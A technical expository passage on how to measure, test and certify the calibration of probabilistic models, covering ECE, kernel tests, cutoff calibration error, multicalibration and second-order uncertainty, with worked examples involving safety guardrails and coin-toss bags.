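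The subtraction does not correct for cancellation, which arises whenever a bin combines different forecasts. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by changing what the model reports. Their method first fits a smooth curve that turns the model's outputs into better probabilities. It then divides these probabilities into B bins with equal numbers of cases and reports only the average for each bin. The model now reports only B distinct probabilities, so an analyst can measure the calibration of exactly the numbers that people will see.

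An older method, histogram binning, also produces a model with B outputs, by reporting the observed frequency in each bin. It estimates each frequency separately, so reaching an error of ε takes a number of cases proportional to B/ε². Fitting a curve first reduces this to roughly 1/ε² + B, provided that some curve of the chosen shape fits well. For 100 outputs and an error of 0.02, ignoring constant factors, histogram binning needs 250,000 cases and fitting a curve first needs 2,600. Both methods erase differences within a bin, so a user cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk if both fall in the lowest bin.

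Comparing Brier scores before and after a correction can show whether it improved calibration, without the need for bins. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into calibration and refinement. A correction that maps different stated probabilities to different new ones leaves the grouping of cases unchanged, so refinement stays the same and any fall in the Brier score comes from the calibration part. When Gruber and Buettner estimated the effect of several corrections on image classifiers, the change in Brier score was stable across test sets of all sizes, while common calibration measures over- or understated the improvement on small ones.

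### Tests of calibration

A statistical test asks a narrower question than an estimate does. Its null hypothesis is that the model is perfectly calibrated, and it rejects this hypothesis if the data would be very unusual under it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, designed a test that doesn't depend on one choice of bins. For each forecast, let e be the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated probability. In a bin with n forecasts the test computes

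[(Σe)² − Σe²] / n²

The subtraction removes the square of each error, which is positive even for a calibrated model. This leaves the products of errors from different cases. They average zero if the model is calibrated, and their average tends to be positive if the predicted probabilities in the bin are generally too high or generally too low.

T-Cal repeats the calculation with 2 bins, 4 bins, 8 bins and so on, and combines the bins' results into one total each time. The analyst simulates outcomes from the stated probabilities, as for the shaded band on a reliability diagram, to find out how large a total chance could produce. The test rejects calibration if the real total is too large for any number of bins. Each limit is stricter than a single test would need, so that the overall rate of false alarms stays at, say, 5%. In the example with forecasts of 0.65 and 0.75, two bins would show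 little. With four bins, the last bin starts at 0.75, so the two forecasts fall in different bins and both errors appear.

Kernel tests dispense with bins. Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022), in *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*, start from the observation that one can draw an artificial outcome from each forecast, for example by letting it rain in a simulation with the stated probability. A model is calibrated exactly when pairs of forecast and real outcome have the same distribution as pairs of forecast and artificial outcome. For yes-or-no events, one version of their measure reduces (up to a constant) to an average over all pairs of cases i and j:

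k(pᵢ, pⱼ) × eᵢ × eⱼ

The kernel k is large when the two stated probabilities are close and small when they are far apart. Two forecasts near 70% add a positive amount if both fail and a negative amount if one fails and the other succeeds. T-Cal uses a similar method, with a kernel that is positive for two forecasts in the same bin and zero otherwise.

The kernel approach also covers models that predict a quantity. Widmann and colleagues fitted a straight line with normally distributed errors to 100 data points and checked it on 50 more. About the right share of values fell below each predicted percentile, but the kernel test rejected calibration at the 5% level.

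If a test does not reject calibration, the model may be calibrated, or the sample may be too small to reveal its errors. Lee and colleagues say that such a test looks for significant evidence of miscalibration and does not show that a model is perfectly calibrated. They also found that a model can pass with a higher ECE than one that fails. On 8,000 images, one corrected version of an image classifier passed with an ECE of 1.84%, and another failed with 1.57%. This may be partly because the second version used only a few distinct probabilities, for which they used a different test. But T-Cal alone passed one version of another classifier with an ECE of 1.76% and rejected one with 1.69%.

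Rejection can also mislead, because no model trained on finite data is perfectly calibrated. With a large enough sample, a test will reject any such model, including one whose errors are too small to matter.

Lee and colleagues calculated how the smallest calibration error that any test can reliably detect depends on the sample size, n. For yes-or-no forecasts, this error is proportional to n^(−2/5) if the model's error changes at a limited rate as the stated probability changes, so detecting an error half as large takes nearly six times as much data. For a model that assigns probabilities to ten classes and must be calibrated on all of them jointly, the exponent is −2/13, and halving the detectable error takes about 90 times as much data.

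### What no amount of data can settle

When a model's forecasts almost never repeat, we can't measure its calibration error from a finite sample without a limit on how quickly the error changes with the forecast. Suppose that near 70% the true frequency swings between 80% and 60%, with each swing taking up a millionth of a percentage point. In any ordinary sample, hardly any two forecasts fall on the same swing, so we can't estimate the frequency within each swing. Overall, about 70% of the outcomes are successes, as they would be if the model were calibrated. A sample large enough to resolve these swings would still miss narrower ones.

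Lee and colleagues proved this as a theorem, assuming only that the true frequency varies continuously with the forecast. Their result applies to any test that wrongly rejects calibrated models at most 5% of the time. For any sample size, there are models with a calibration error of at least 0.10 that such a test will miss at least 95% of the time, or arbitrarily close to that. On those models, the test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting 5% of models at random.

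Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, proved a related result about methods for producing calibrated models. If a method uses n cases and guarantees a low ECE for every possible source of data, most forecasts from the model it returns must usually take no more than about n² distinct values, except where outcomes are nearly certain. The n² limit arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. When n forecasts are drawn from many more than n² values, repeats are rare, and without repeats nobody can compare a stated probability with a frequency. The result rules out such a guarantee for any method whose outputs vary continuously, including Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's outputs.

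For a model with continuous outputs, a measured calibration error has no guaranteed meaning without the assumption that the model's errors change gradually, which the test data cannot confirm. This assumption is reasonable for many models. A network trained to separate harmful actions from harmless ones, for example, will probably give higher numbers to more harmful groups and have errors that change gradually. Lee and colleagues give a rough argument that image classifiers may meet their condition, though they expect it to fail for models with abrupt jumps, such as decision trees trained on yes-or-no features.

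### Certified upper limits

For safety, an upper limit on calibration error is more useful than a failure to find any. Ciosek and colleagues (December 2025) give two such limits. Both hold for any finite number of independent cases, and both depend on an explicit condition rather than a vague assumption that the model is well behaved.

The first limits the total variation of the calibration function, which is the sum of all its rises and falls as the stated probability goes from 0 to 1. If the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises, the total is at most 1. A dip of 0.2 followed by a recovery adds up to 0.4. The analyst splits the data into two parts and uses the first to fit a step function η̂ (an estimate of the calibration function η), choosing the steps so that η̂ follows the outcomes without too many jumps. The second part gives the average distance between the stated probabilities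 s and η̂. Since

average |s − η| ≤ average |s − η̂| + average |η̂ − η|

the analyst can add a margin for the error in η̂ and another for sampling error, and so obtain a limit on the true calibration error. The margins depend on the assumed total variation, which the data cannot verify.

The second limit makes the model smooth, so smoothness need not be assumed. The software adds a small random amount to every probability before reporting it. A reported 70% then mixes cases that the model rated at 69%, 70% and 71%, so the calibration function of the reported numbers cannot change abruptly. For noise of width h, the function's slope is at most 1/(2h). Ciosek and colleagues used a width of 1/64, or about 1.6 percentage points, on film reviews, spam and images, and the models remained almost as good at telling cases apart.

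The certificate applies to the noisy probabilities, so people must act on those. That is harmless for a decision at 50% but not for a guardrail with a threshold of 1%. With noise of this width, an original estimate near zero would become about 2% on average, because the noise can only push it upward. Narrower noise would distort low estimates less, but it would also weaken the limit on the slope and require more data.

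Even at 1/64, the required sample is large. Ciosek and colleagues estimate that certifying an error to within about 0.01 takes about ten million cases, and they report a figure of about 0.02 for that many cases in their experiments. In theory the margin shrinks with the cube root of the sample, so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 would take ten billion cases. The limit based on total variation shrinks even more slowly, with the fourth root.

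Ordinary ECE often gets much closer to the true calibration error with far less data. In simulations with four known calibration functions, it did very well on three but failed completely on the fourth, where its error did not shrink as the sample grew. An analyst with a real model does not know which kind of calibration function the model has. Ciosek and colleagues advise adding noise where possible and otherwise assuming limited variation, and they regard the problem as practically intractable without one or the other.

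The Brier score gives a cruder limit that doesn't need this condition. The score is the sum of the mean squared calibration gap and a term that is never negative, so the root-mean-square calibration gap is at most the square root of the score. For the forecaster in the ten-day table, this limit is 0.46, while the actual gap over those days is 0.11. The limit is informative only for a model that gives confident predictions and is nearly always right. For example, a Brier score of 0.01 guarantees a gap of at most 0.10.

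### Measures that can be estimated and measures that protect decisions

ECE is hard to measure partly because it can jump when the forecasts barely change, an objection Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues raise in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*. They propose the distance from calibration, which is the average amount the forecasts would have to change to match the nearest perfectly calibrated model.

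Rossellini and colleagues ask two things of any such measure: whether a sample can estimate it, and whether a low value protects someone who acts on the forecasts. They illustrate the conflict with an event that happens 75% of the time. A model that always says 75% is perfectly calibrated. Now let a second model say 74% whenever the event is going to happen and 76% whenever it is not. No forecast has moved by more than one point, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.01. But the event always follows a forecast of 74% and never follows one of 76%, so

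ECE = 0.75 × |1 − 0.74| + 0.25 × |0 − 0.76| = 0.385

A ten-bin estimate would put both forecasts in the 0.7 to 0.8 bin, compare their average of 0.745 with the observed frequency of 0.75, and give an error of 0.005.

Suppose somebody takes precautions when the forecast is at least 75%. If the loss is 0.75 for a needless precaution and 0.25 for a missed event, 75% is the right threshold for a calibrated forecast. With the second model, they take precautions exactly when the event does not happen. Their average loss is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, twice what it would be if the forecast were always 75%, even though the second model's distance is only 0.01. They would lose nothing if they reversed the rule and took precautions only when the forecast was below 75%, but they could not learn this from the distance either.

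Rossellini and colleagues therefore propose a third measure, Cutoff Calibration Error. It looks at every possible interval of stated probabilities, and in each one takes the average of outcome minus forecast, counting cases outside the interval as zero. The largest absolute value is the error:

Cutoff error = largest over all intervals I of |E[(Y − f(X)) × 1{f(X) in I}]|

For the second model, the worst interval includes the 74% forecasts but not the 76% forecasts, so the error is 0.75 × 0.26 = 0.195. The measure suits decisions with a threshold because the forecasts above any threshold form an interval.

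With costs scaled as in the example, so that the two kinds of mistake cost t and 1 − t for a threshold t, Rossellini and colleagues proved two limits on losses:

loss from acting on the forecasts − loss under the best possible reading of them ≤ ECE

loss from acting on the forecasts − loss under the best monotone reading ≤ 2 × Cutoff error

A monotone reading moves in one direction as the forecast rises. Reading the forecasts backwards is monotone, so in the example both left-hand sides are 0.375, and the limits are 0.385 and 0.39. Carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50% isn't, because the decision switches to yes and then back to no as the chance rises.

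| Measure | Value for the 74%/76% model | Can a sample estimate it? | Does a low value limit losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.385 | Only with few distinct forecasts or an assumption about smoothness | Yes, against any reading |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.01 | Approximately | No |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | 0.195 | Yes | Yes, against monotone readings |

Restricting the comparison to monotone readings loses very little, because the Cutoff error leaves out the part of the problem that nobody can measure or exploit. If the true frequency swings between 80% and 60% within a tiny range, ECE is 0.10 but the Cutoff error is close to zero, because every interval averages over many swings. Someone who could follow the swings would make better decisions, but nobody could learn to do so from a sample.

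Estimating this measure requires independent cases but no assumption about the calibration function. With 95% confidence, the estimate from n cases is within 22.4/√n of the true value. The constant is conservative, and with a thousand cases the guaranteed margin is about 0.71, too wide to be useful. A margin of 0.05 takes about 200,000 cases, and a margin of 0.01 takes about five million. ECE takes ten million and requires adding noise to the forecasts, and halving its margin takes eight times as many cases instead of four.

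The limits on scaled loss also need to be converted into limits on real loss. Suppose blocking a harmless action causes a loss of 1 and permitting a harmful one causes a loss of 99, so the right threshold is 1%. The scaled losses are 0.01 and 0.99, so real losses are 100 times the scaled ones. A Cutoff error of 0.01 allows an extra loss of up to 2 per action, which is more than the loss from blocking everything. A guardrail that rates every action's chance of harm at 0%, when 1% of actions are harmful, has a Cutoff error of exactly 0.01. Protecting against rare, severe harms requires a much smaller error, and therefore may require more outcomes than anyone can collect.

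### Why distance from calibration is hard to pin down

Rossellini and colleagues treat distance from calibration as a quantity that can be estimated from a sample. Błasiok and colleagues identify three substitutes that can be estimated efficiently, but these bound the distance only loosely. One of them, smooth calibration error, is at most twice the distance and at least an eighth of its square, so if the smooth calibration error is 0.02, the distance could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.40.

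Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, shows that the distance itself is much harder to compute. A perfectly calibrated model sorts the possible inputs into groups and states the frequency for each group. Finding the nearest such model means searching over all possible groupings, and ten inputs can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Qiao proved that the exact calculation is NP-hard even when the true probability for every input is known, so presumably no method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Approximations are feasible, but their running time rises steeply with the accuracy required.

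A sample size proportional to 1/ε³ is enough to ensure that the distance from calibration measured in the sample exceeds the true distance by no more than ε, however many different inputs are possible. Ensuring that the estimate is also not too low, which is the dangerous mistake in a safety check, requires at least on the order of √N/ε cases, where N is the number of possible inputs. With a trillion possible inputs and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about a hundred million cases. In a smaller sample, few inputs appear twice, and without repeats an analyst cannot distinguish events that each have a 50% chance from a mixture of certain and impossible events.

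Qiao also notes that Błasiok and colleagues had shown that the distance cannot be determined from a list of forecasts and outcomes without knowing which input each forecast was for. An outside auditor who receives only the list therefore cannot calculate the distance, even with unlimited data, but can calculate the Cutoff error. This limitation and the lack of protection for decisions make distance from calibration a poor basis for approving a guardrail, though theorists can still use it to compare other measures.

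### Calibrated overall and wrong for each group

A low value on any of the three measures describes the cases as a whole, so the forecasts can still be miscalibrated for particular groups. Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to decide who gets a follow-up visit, and 1,000 patients have a score of 30%.

| Patients with a score of 30% | Number | Fell ill | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 500 | 200 | 40% |
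| Younger | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The score is perfectly calibrated overall, so ECE, distance from calibration and Cutoff error would all be zero, but it is wrong by ten points for every patient. If the hospital visits patients whose predicted risk is above 35%, it misses 500 older people who should have had a visit.

The hospital could recalibrate separately for the old and the young. As Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, points out, this stops working when groups overlap or are too numerous to list. An older patient from a particular clinic belongs to two groups, and correcting the score for one can spoil it for the other. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks for calibration on every group in a chosen family at the same time. For each group g, with g(X) equal to 1 for members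 and 0 for everyone else, the requirement is

Σ over stated values v of |E[g(X) × 1{p(X) = v} × (v − Y)]| ≤ ε

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for either group. The first factor is the group's share of patients. It appears because the average runs over all patients, and it weakens the protection for small groups. With ε at 0.01, the score could be off by 20 percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of patients.

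*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how much data it takes to learn such a predictor. If the family of groups can grow as the target error ε shrinks, the number of cases needed is proportional to 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration needs only 1/ε², partly because a model can achieve it by predicting the overall frequency every time. At an error of 0.01, multicalibration therefore takes a million cases and ordinary calibration ten thousand, before constant factors. With a fixed list of groups, multicalibration also needs only 1/ε², because the learner can divide people by every combination of memberships and estimate one frequency for each. But ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, which raises the requirement at an error of 0.01 from ten thousand cases to about ten million.

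For a regulator who has to check a finished model rather than train one, the main obstacle is computation, not data. Okoroafor shows that data in proportion to (m + d)/ε² is enough, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of different probabilities the model uses and d is the VC dimension of the family of groups, a measure of its complexity. But the error in a group may be upward or downward at each stated probability, and the known method tries all 2^m combinations of directions, which is about 2^100 for a model that reports whole percentages.

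Okoroafor proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that for some families of groups no fast method can closely approximate multicalibration error. For those families, it is easier to train a multicalibrated model than to check whether a given model is multicalibrated. A faster check exists, but it is accurate only to within a factor of √m, where m is the number of distinct values the model can predict. That factor is about ten for predictions in whole percentages.

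These results concern families of groups too large to list. If the regulator can name twenty groups that matter, checking each one is simple, but the guarantee then covers only those twenty. In the earlier example of a guardrail that rated 10,000 actions at 1% each, the actions an agent picked for their high reward had a harm rate of 50%. A multicalibrated guardrail would have avoided this error only if somebody had included high-reward actions among the groups.

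### A procedure for checking

Someone who has to decide whether a model's probabilities are good enough to act on can combine these results as follows.

Calibration error must be measured on held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in training the model, recalibrating it, or choosing the bins and thresholds. Kumar and colleagues divide their data into three parts for this reason. If developers adjust the model after seeing the result, those cases are no longer held out for the next test.

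**The best measure depends on the decision.** If a guardrail permits every action with an estimate below 5%, the frequency of harm among those actions matters most. If different users will apply different thresholds, Cutoff error covers all of those thresholds. ECE is appropriate when people may use the forecasts in any way, and it is safest to quote for a model that reports only a few distinct values. Groups that would suffer from an error hidden in the average need a separate check.

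**Reporting an interval.** Suppose a guardrail is meant to keep harm below 5%, and 14 of 400 held-out actions with estimates below 5% turn out to be harmful. The observed frequency is 3.5%, but the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 5.4%, so the data do not establish that harm is below 5%. With 56 harmful actions out of 1,600, the observed frequency is the same, but the upper limit is about 4.4%, which does establish it. This takes far fewer cases than certifying the Cutoff error, because the analyst fixed one interval of estimates in advance and did not need a guarantee for all such intervals at once.

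A report of calibration error should state its assumptions, so that a reader who doubts one knows which part of the result to discount. The calculation with 1,600 actions assumes that reviewers classified every outcome correctly, that the cases are independent, and that future actions will come from the same source. If the 1,600 actions came from 40 long sessions, and one misunderstanding could spoil a whole session, the real upper limit is higher than 4.4%, and the analyst should calculate it from the variation between sessions. A report of a certified ECE must also state either the assumed total variation or the noise added to the forecasts.

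## Checking a stated uncertainty about a probability

A model can also estimate how far its probability might be from the true one. For example, a guardrail might output a 1% chance of harm, give or take half a percentage point. Checking this margin of error is one level up in the regress that worried Hume, and it requires a different kind of data than checking the probability itself.

### Chance and ignorance

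Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the event itself, such as how a fair coin will land. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more information could remove, which here means not knowing the true probability.

Imagine two bags of coins that all look alike. The fair bag holds only fair coins. In the trick bag, half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. A forecaster who gives each coin a 50% chance of heads is calibrated on both bags, but this forecast is exactly right for every coin in the fair bag and wrong by 50 points for every coin in the trick bag.

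Tossing each coin twice soon shows which bag is which, but tossing each coin once cannot, because about half the tosses land heads with either bag, however many coins are tossed.

| Result of two tosses | Fair bag | Trick bag |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Two tails | 25% | 50% |

Let θ be a coin's true probability of heads, which can vary from coin to coin. The chance that a randomly drawn coin lands heads is the average, E[θ]. Two tosses of the same coin are independent, so that coin lands heads twice with probability θ², and the chance for a randomly drawn coin is E[θ²]. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so

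Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]² = P(both heads) − P(heads)²

The variance in the chance of heads across a bag's coins is the probability that a randomly drawn coin lands heads on both of two tosses, minus the square of P(heads). This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair bag. For the trick bag, where half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, it is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. In a third bag, half the coins land heads 30% of the time and half 70%, so two heads come up 29% of the time and the variance is 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04, a standard deviation of 20 points. Tossing each drawn coin only once can't distinguish the bags, because P(heads) is 50% for all three.

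*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A model assigns a 50% probability that a cast is needed to each X-ray in a group. All of these scans may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to distinguish them. One diagnosis per scan isn't enough to tell which is true. If a second doctor independently judges each scan, the two doctors will disagree on about half of the scans in the first case and none in the second.

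Ruling out a small variance takes many pairs of tosses. If somebody tosses 100 coins from the fair bag twice each, chance alone can easily move the estimated variance by 0.05 (two standard errors). A variance of 0.05 would mean that the coins' chances of heads typically differ from 50% by 22 percentage points. With 10,000 coins, the margin is 0.005, which still allows typical differences of 7 points.

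Some researchers, including Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, instead use "epistemic" for how unusual an input is, as when a network trained on pictures of cows and camels receives a picture of a screwdriver. Pairs of outcomes for cows and camels don't show what the network will do with screwdrivers, so distribution shift remains a separate problem.

### Predicting pairs of answers

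Real inputs don't come labelled by group, and a model may treat many different inputs alike. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to estimate how much the true probabilities vary among those inputs. They collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict the first, then to predict the second given the first. If the model's probabilities are already correct for that question, the first answer won't improve its prediction of the second, so the size of any improvement shows how much the model had not learned about the question.

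For an answer y, their estimate of the variance is

V = p(y) × [p(y again, after seeing y) − p(y)]

In the trick bag, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 50% to 100%, so V = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the fair bag, the probability stays at 50%, so V = 0. This is equivalent to the earlier formula, because p(y) times the probability of a repeat is the probability of getting y twice. Once the model is trained, nobody has to supply a second answer. The software feeds the model's own answer back to it as if an expert had given it, and measures how much the probability of that answer rises.

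A model is second-order calibrated if, among the inputs it treats alike, its stated probability equals the average of the true probabilities and its stated variance equals their variance. With more than two possible answers, the covariances must match too. Johnson and colleagues proved that a model is second-order calibrated if it is calibrated in the ordinary sense at predicting pairs. Conversely, every second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs. An analyst can therefore check a stated variance by applying the ordinary calibration tests to pairs, subject to the same finite-sample limits.

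Calibration on pairs guarantees that in at least 95% of cases with a stated variance of V, the true probability is within √(V/0.05) of the stated one. For V = 0.0005, that is 10 percentage points. For V = 0.04, it is 89 points, which is too wide to be useful. The actual errors can be much smaller than this bound: in the bag of 30% and 70% coins, every coin is within 20 points of the forecast.

The other guarantee concerns answers that an expert would never give. The chance that y is such an answer is at most 1 − C, where

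C = p(y) / p(y again, after seeing y)

For heads in the trick bag, C is 0.5/1, so the limit is 50%, which matches the half of the coins that never land heads. In the fair bag, C is 1 and the limit is zero.

Real models are never perfectly calibrated on pairs, so Johnson and colleagues give a correction for yes-or-no questions. For each held-out input, they subtract the stated probability from each of the two outcomes and multiply the two errors. On average, the product equals the squared difference between the stated and true probabilities for that input. T-Cal instead multiplies errors from *different* cases with similar forecasts. For a forecast of 50% on the trick bag, T-Cal's products average zero, while products from two flips of the same coin average 0.25. Johnson and colleagues compare their products with the stated variances and widen the model's intervals if the variances are too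 small. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the model, but it holds only on average over inputs, not for each one.

### What the experiments found

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by at least 50 people. The share of people choosing each label served as its true probability, so they could compare stated variances with actual squared errors. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the central pixels. SNGP, a method in the table, is a network that approximates a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of uncertainty about a curve.

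| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated variance (harder) | Actual squared error (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, and engineers often treat disagreement among them as a measure of ignorance. Here the disagreement stayed the same on the harder task while the error nearly tripled. The ensemble's ordinary calibration error was also the same on both tasks, at 0.03, so neither measure reflected the increase. Networks of the same design, trained on the same data, can make the same error and agree on the wrong probability.

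In another experiment, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Early digits appeared often in training and later ones rarely. When asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model assigned a probability of 0.2% to a statement that the digit is spelled "seven". With that statement included in its input as an expert's answer, the probability rose to 2.4%, so C was only 0.09. Across 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit of 1 − C. In rare cases C was 10,000 or more, which is impossible for a calibrated model. This happened mostly when the model's own first answer was garbled. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting answers for which C is far from 1 in either direction.

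In the third test, which was about unsafe actions, a model learned to cross a grid by imitating experts who always knew which part of a frozen lake was dangerous. The model could see the dangerous patch only half the time, and when the patch was hidden, ordinary imitation would have it cross at random. One expert's route across the ice shows that the route is safe, which raises the probability that another expert would take it. C is therefore low for such routes, and with a limit of 5% on 1 − C, the model went around the lake whenever the patch was hidden, although it had never seen an accident in training. Both the π model and the lake model were small and learned artificial tasks, so these experiments show that the method can work, but not how well it would work for a large model on open-ended questions.

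### More outcomes per case

Pairs reveal the average and variance of the true probabilities but not their full distribution. Suppose that 84% of the coins in a bag are fair, 8% always land heads and 8% always land tails. The variance is 0.04, the same as in the bag of 30% and 70% coins, and even three tosses per coin produce the same frequencies for both bags. With four tosses the frequencies differ, as four heads come up 13.25% of the time in the new bag and 12.41% in the other. The difference between the bags could be important for a guardrail, because only the new bag contains cases that are certain to cause harm.

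Ahdritz and colleagues extended the theory from two labels per case to any number k. They showed that k labels are enough to estimate the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ, and that the error in the recovered distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. On CIFAR-10H, their estimates of how much people disagreed about the images kept improving well beyond k = 2. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight close-up. People recognised these easily, so more training could help with them. The images with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous, and the annotators disagreed about them too.

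Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, worked out how many pairs it takes to measure second-order calibration error. As in the earlier work on ordinary calibration, they added a little random noise so that the error can't change abruptly, but they added it to both the stated probability and the stated variance. The margin of error then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. They proved that no method can do much better.

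Paired outcomes can also correct a bad variance. The analyst fits one smooth curve that predicts the outcome from the model's stated probability and variance, and another that predicts from the same two numbers whether both outcomes in a pair are positive. The second curve minus the square of the first gives the new variance. One simulation used 20 networks trained on only 24 examples, and their disagreement was almost unrelated to the true variance (a correlation of 0.10). Correction with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

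### Why single outcomes are not enough

Most datasets have one outcome per input, and several methods try to train a model on such data to output its own epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed why this goes wrong. In these methods, the model outputs a whole distribution Q over possible probabilities, and training penalises it by the average loss of a probability drawn from Q. With the Brier score and an outcome y, the penalty is

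average of (θ − y)² = (mean of Q − y)² + Var(Q)

Any spread in Q adds to the penalty, so the penalty is lowest when Q puts all its weight on a single value. After two heads in three tosses, that value is 2/3 for the coin's probability of heads. It is also 2/3 after 2,000 heads in 3,000 tosses, even though that result justifies far more certainty.

Some methods add a penalty for departing from a prior distribution, which stops Q from collapsing to a point. But then the uncertainty the model reports depends on how heavily the designer weights that penalty. According to Jessica's statistics blog post *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, this line of work, which includes the follow-up *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), concludes that no loss function rewards honest reports of second-order uncertainty the way a proper scoring rule rewards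 honest probabilities.

Bengs and colleagues argue that the problem arises because epistemic uncertainty has no true value. A coin has one fixed probability of heads, so nobody can observe a sample of its probabilities. Second-order calibration avoids this by using a different quantity, the variance in probability across all the inputs that a model treats alike, which does have a true value. This variance is undefined for a single coin that wasn't drawn from a known bag, and how unsure to be about that coin after three tosses depends on one's prior.

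A recent proposal tries to check stated uncertainty with single outcomes. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, defines "epistemic calibration" for models that output a distribution of predictions. It requires that, among cases with the same distribution, the event's frequency r equals the distribution's mean. Hoarau shows that this is equivalent to requiring that the average squared distance between r and the individual predictions equals the variance of those predictions. That sounds like a check on the variance, but for any distribution of predictions

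average squared distance from r = variance + (r − mean)²

so the requirement is met whenever the mean is right, however large or small the variance. A model that says "exactly 50%" for every coin in the trick bag passes, and so does one that says "either 0% or 100%, equally likely" for every coin in the fair bag. The check is still stricter than ordinary calibration, because it can catch a model whose average prediction is wrong only in cases where its predictions are widely spread.

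### Testing a set of models

A system can report a range instead of a variance, for example from the lowest to the highest probability given by several models. The range is valid if it contains the true probability for every input. In *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) test a consequence of validity that can be checked with one observed outcome per input. If the range is valid, some weighted average of the models' probabilities must be calibrated, where the weights may differ from input to input.

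Their test trains a network on separate data to find the weights that give the best-calibrated average. It then runs an ordinary calibration test on that average and rejects the set if the average fails. In experiments with known true probabilities, it wrongly rejected valid sets at about the intended rate, though sometimes slightly more often, because the learned weights weren't always the best ones for new data. An earlier test that used the same weights for every input rejected valid sets far less often than intended and missed more of the invalid ones.

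Rejection is evidence that the range misses the truth somewhere, but passing shows much less. Suppose one model assigns 40% to every coin in the trick bag and another assigns 60%. Their equal average, 50%, is calibrated, so the set should pass, even though no coin in the bag has a true probability between 40% and 60%. A set with one model that always gives 0% and another that always gives 100% is valid for any data, but its range of 0% to 100% gives the user no information.

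The test result can also depend on how the analyst measures calibration error. Jürgens and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The ensembles passed comfortably with a measure based on the logarithmic score, but the test firmly rejected them with one based on squared differences.

### When a point forecast is enough

One objection is that decisions need only the calibrated probability. As Jessica puts it, someone who chooses an action purely from a calibrated prediction can't do better than treat it as the true probability. This is because an action's expected loss is a weighted average of its losses with and without the event, and the weights depend only on the event's probability. Someone betting on a single toss should therefore accept the same odds for either bag.

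The objection fails when the decision-maker can gather more information before acting. Suppose a player wins 1 for calling a toss correctly and loses 1 for calling it wrongly. Without further information, the bet is worth zero on average for either bag. A practice toss of the same coin is worthless if the coin is from the fair bag, but worth 1 if it is from the trick bag, because the player then knows how the next toss will land. For any bag with half heads overall,

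value of a practice toss = 4 × Var(θ)

If a practice toss costs 0.1, the player should buy one only when the variance is above 0.025. This decision depends on the size of the variance, so it isn't enough for the model to rank cases correctly by uncertainty.

Ciosek and colleagues simulated a clinic with the same problem. It can send borderline patients to a panel of specialists at a cost of 0.06 each. Some patients are truly ambiguous, with a probability near 50%, and sending them loses about 0.06. Others belong to one of two hidden types, with probabilities of 12% and 88%, and sending them gains about 0.23. The model gives all of these patients about 50%, so methods that correct only the probability referred almost nobody. The model's uncorrected variance ranked the patients correctly but was too low for the hidden types, so the clinic referred none of them when it required a predicted gain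 of about 0.06. With the corrected variance, the clinic did almost as well as if it had known the true values.

Ciosek and colleagues repeated the exercise with real labels from people who had judged the sentiment of messages about the weather. The task was to find messages on which two new judges would disagree. When 5% of messages could be audited, selecting them by corrected variance found 46.4 disagreements per 100 audited, compared with 30.9 for the best method that corrected only the probability and 49.8 for perfect knowledge. However, they chose the mix of messages and constructed the model's scores so that neither score was informative alone, so the advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

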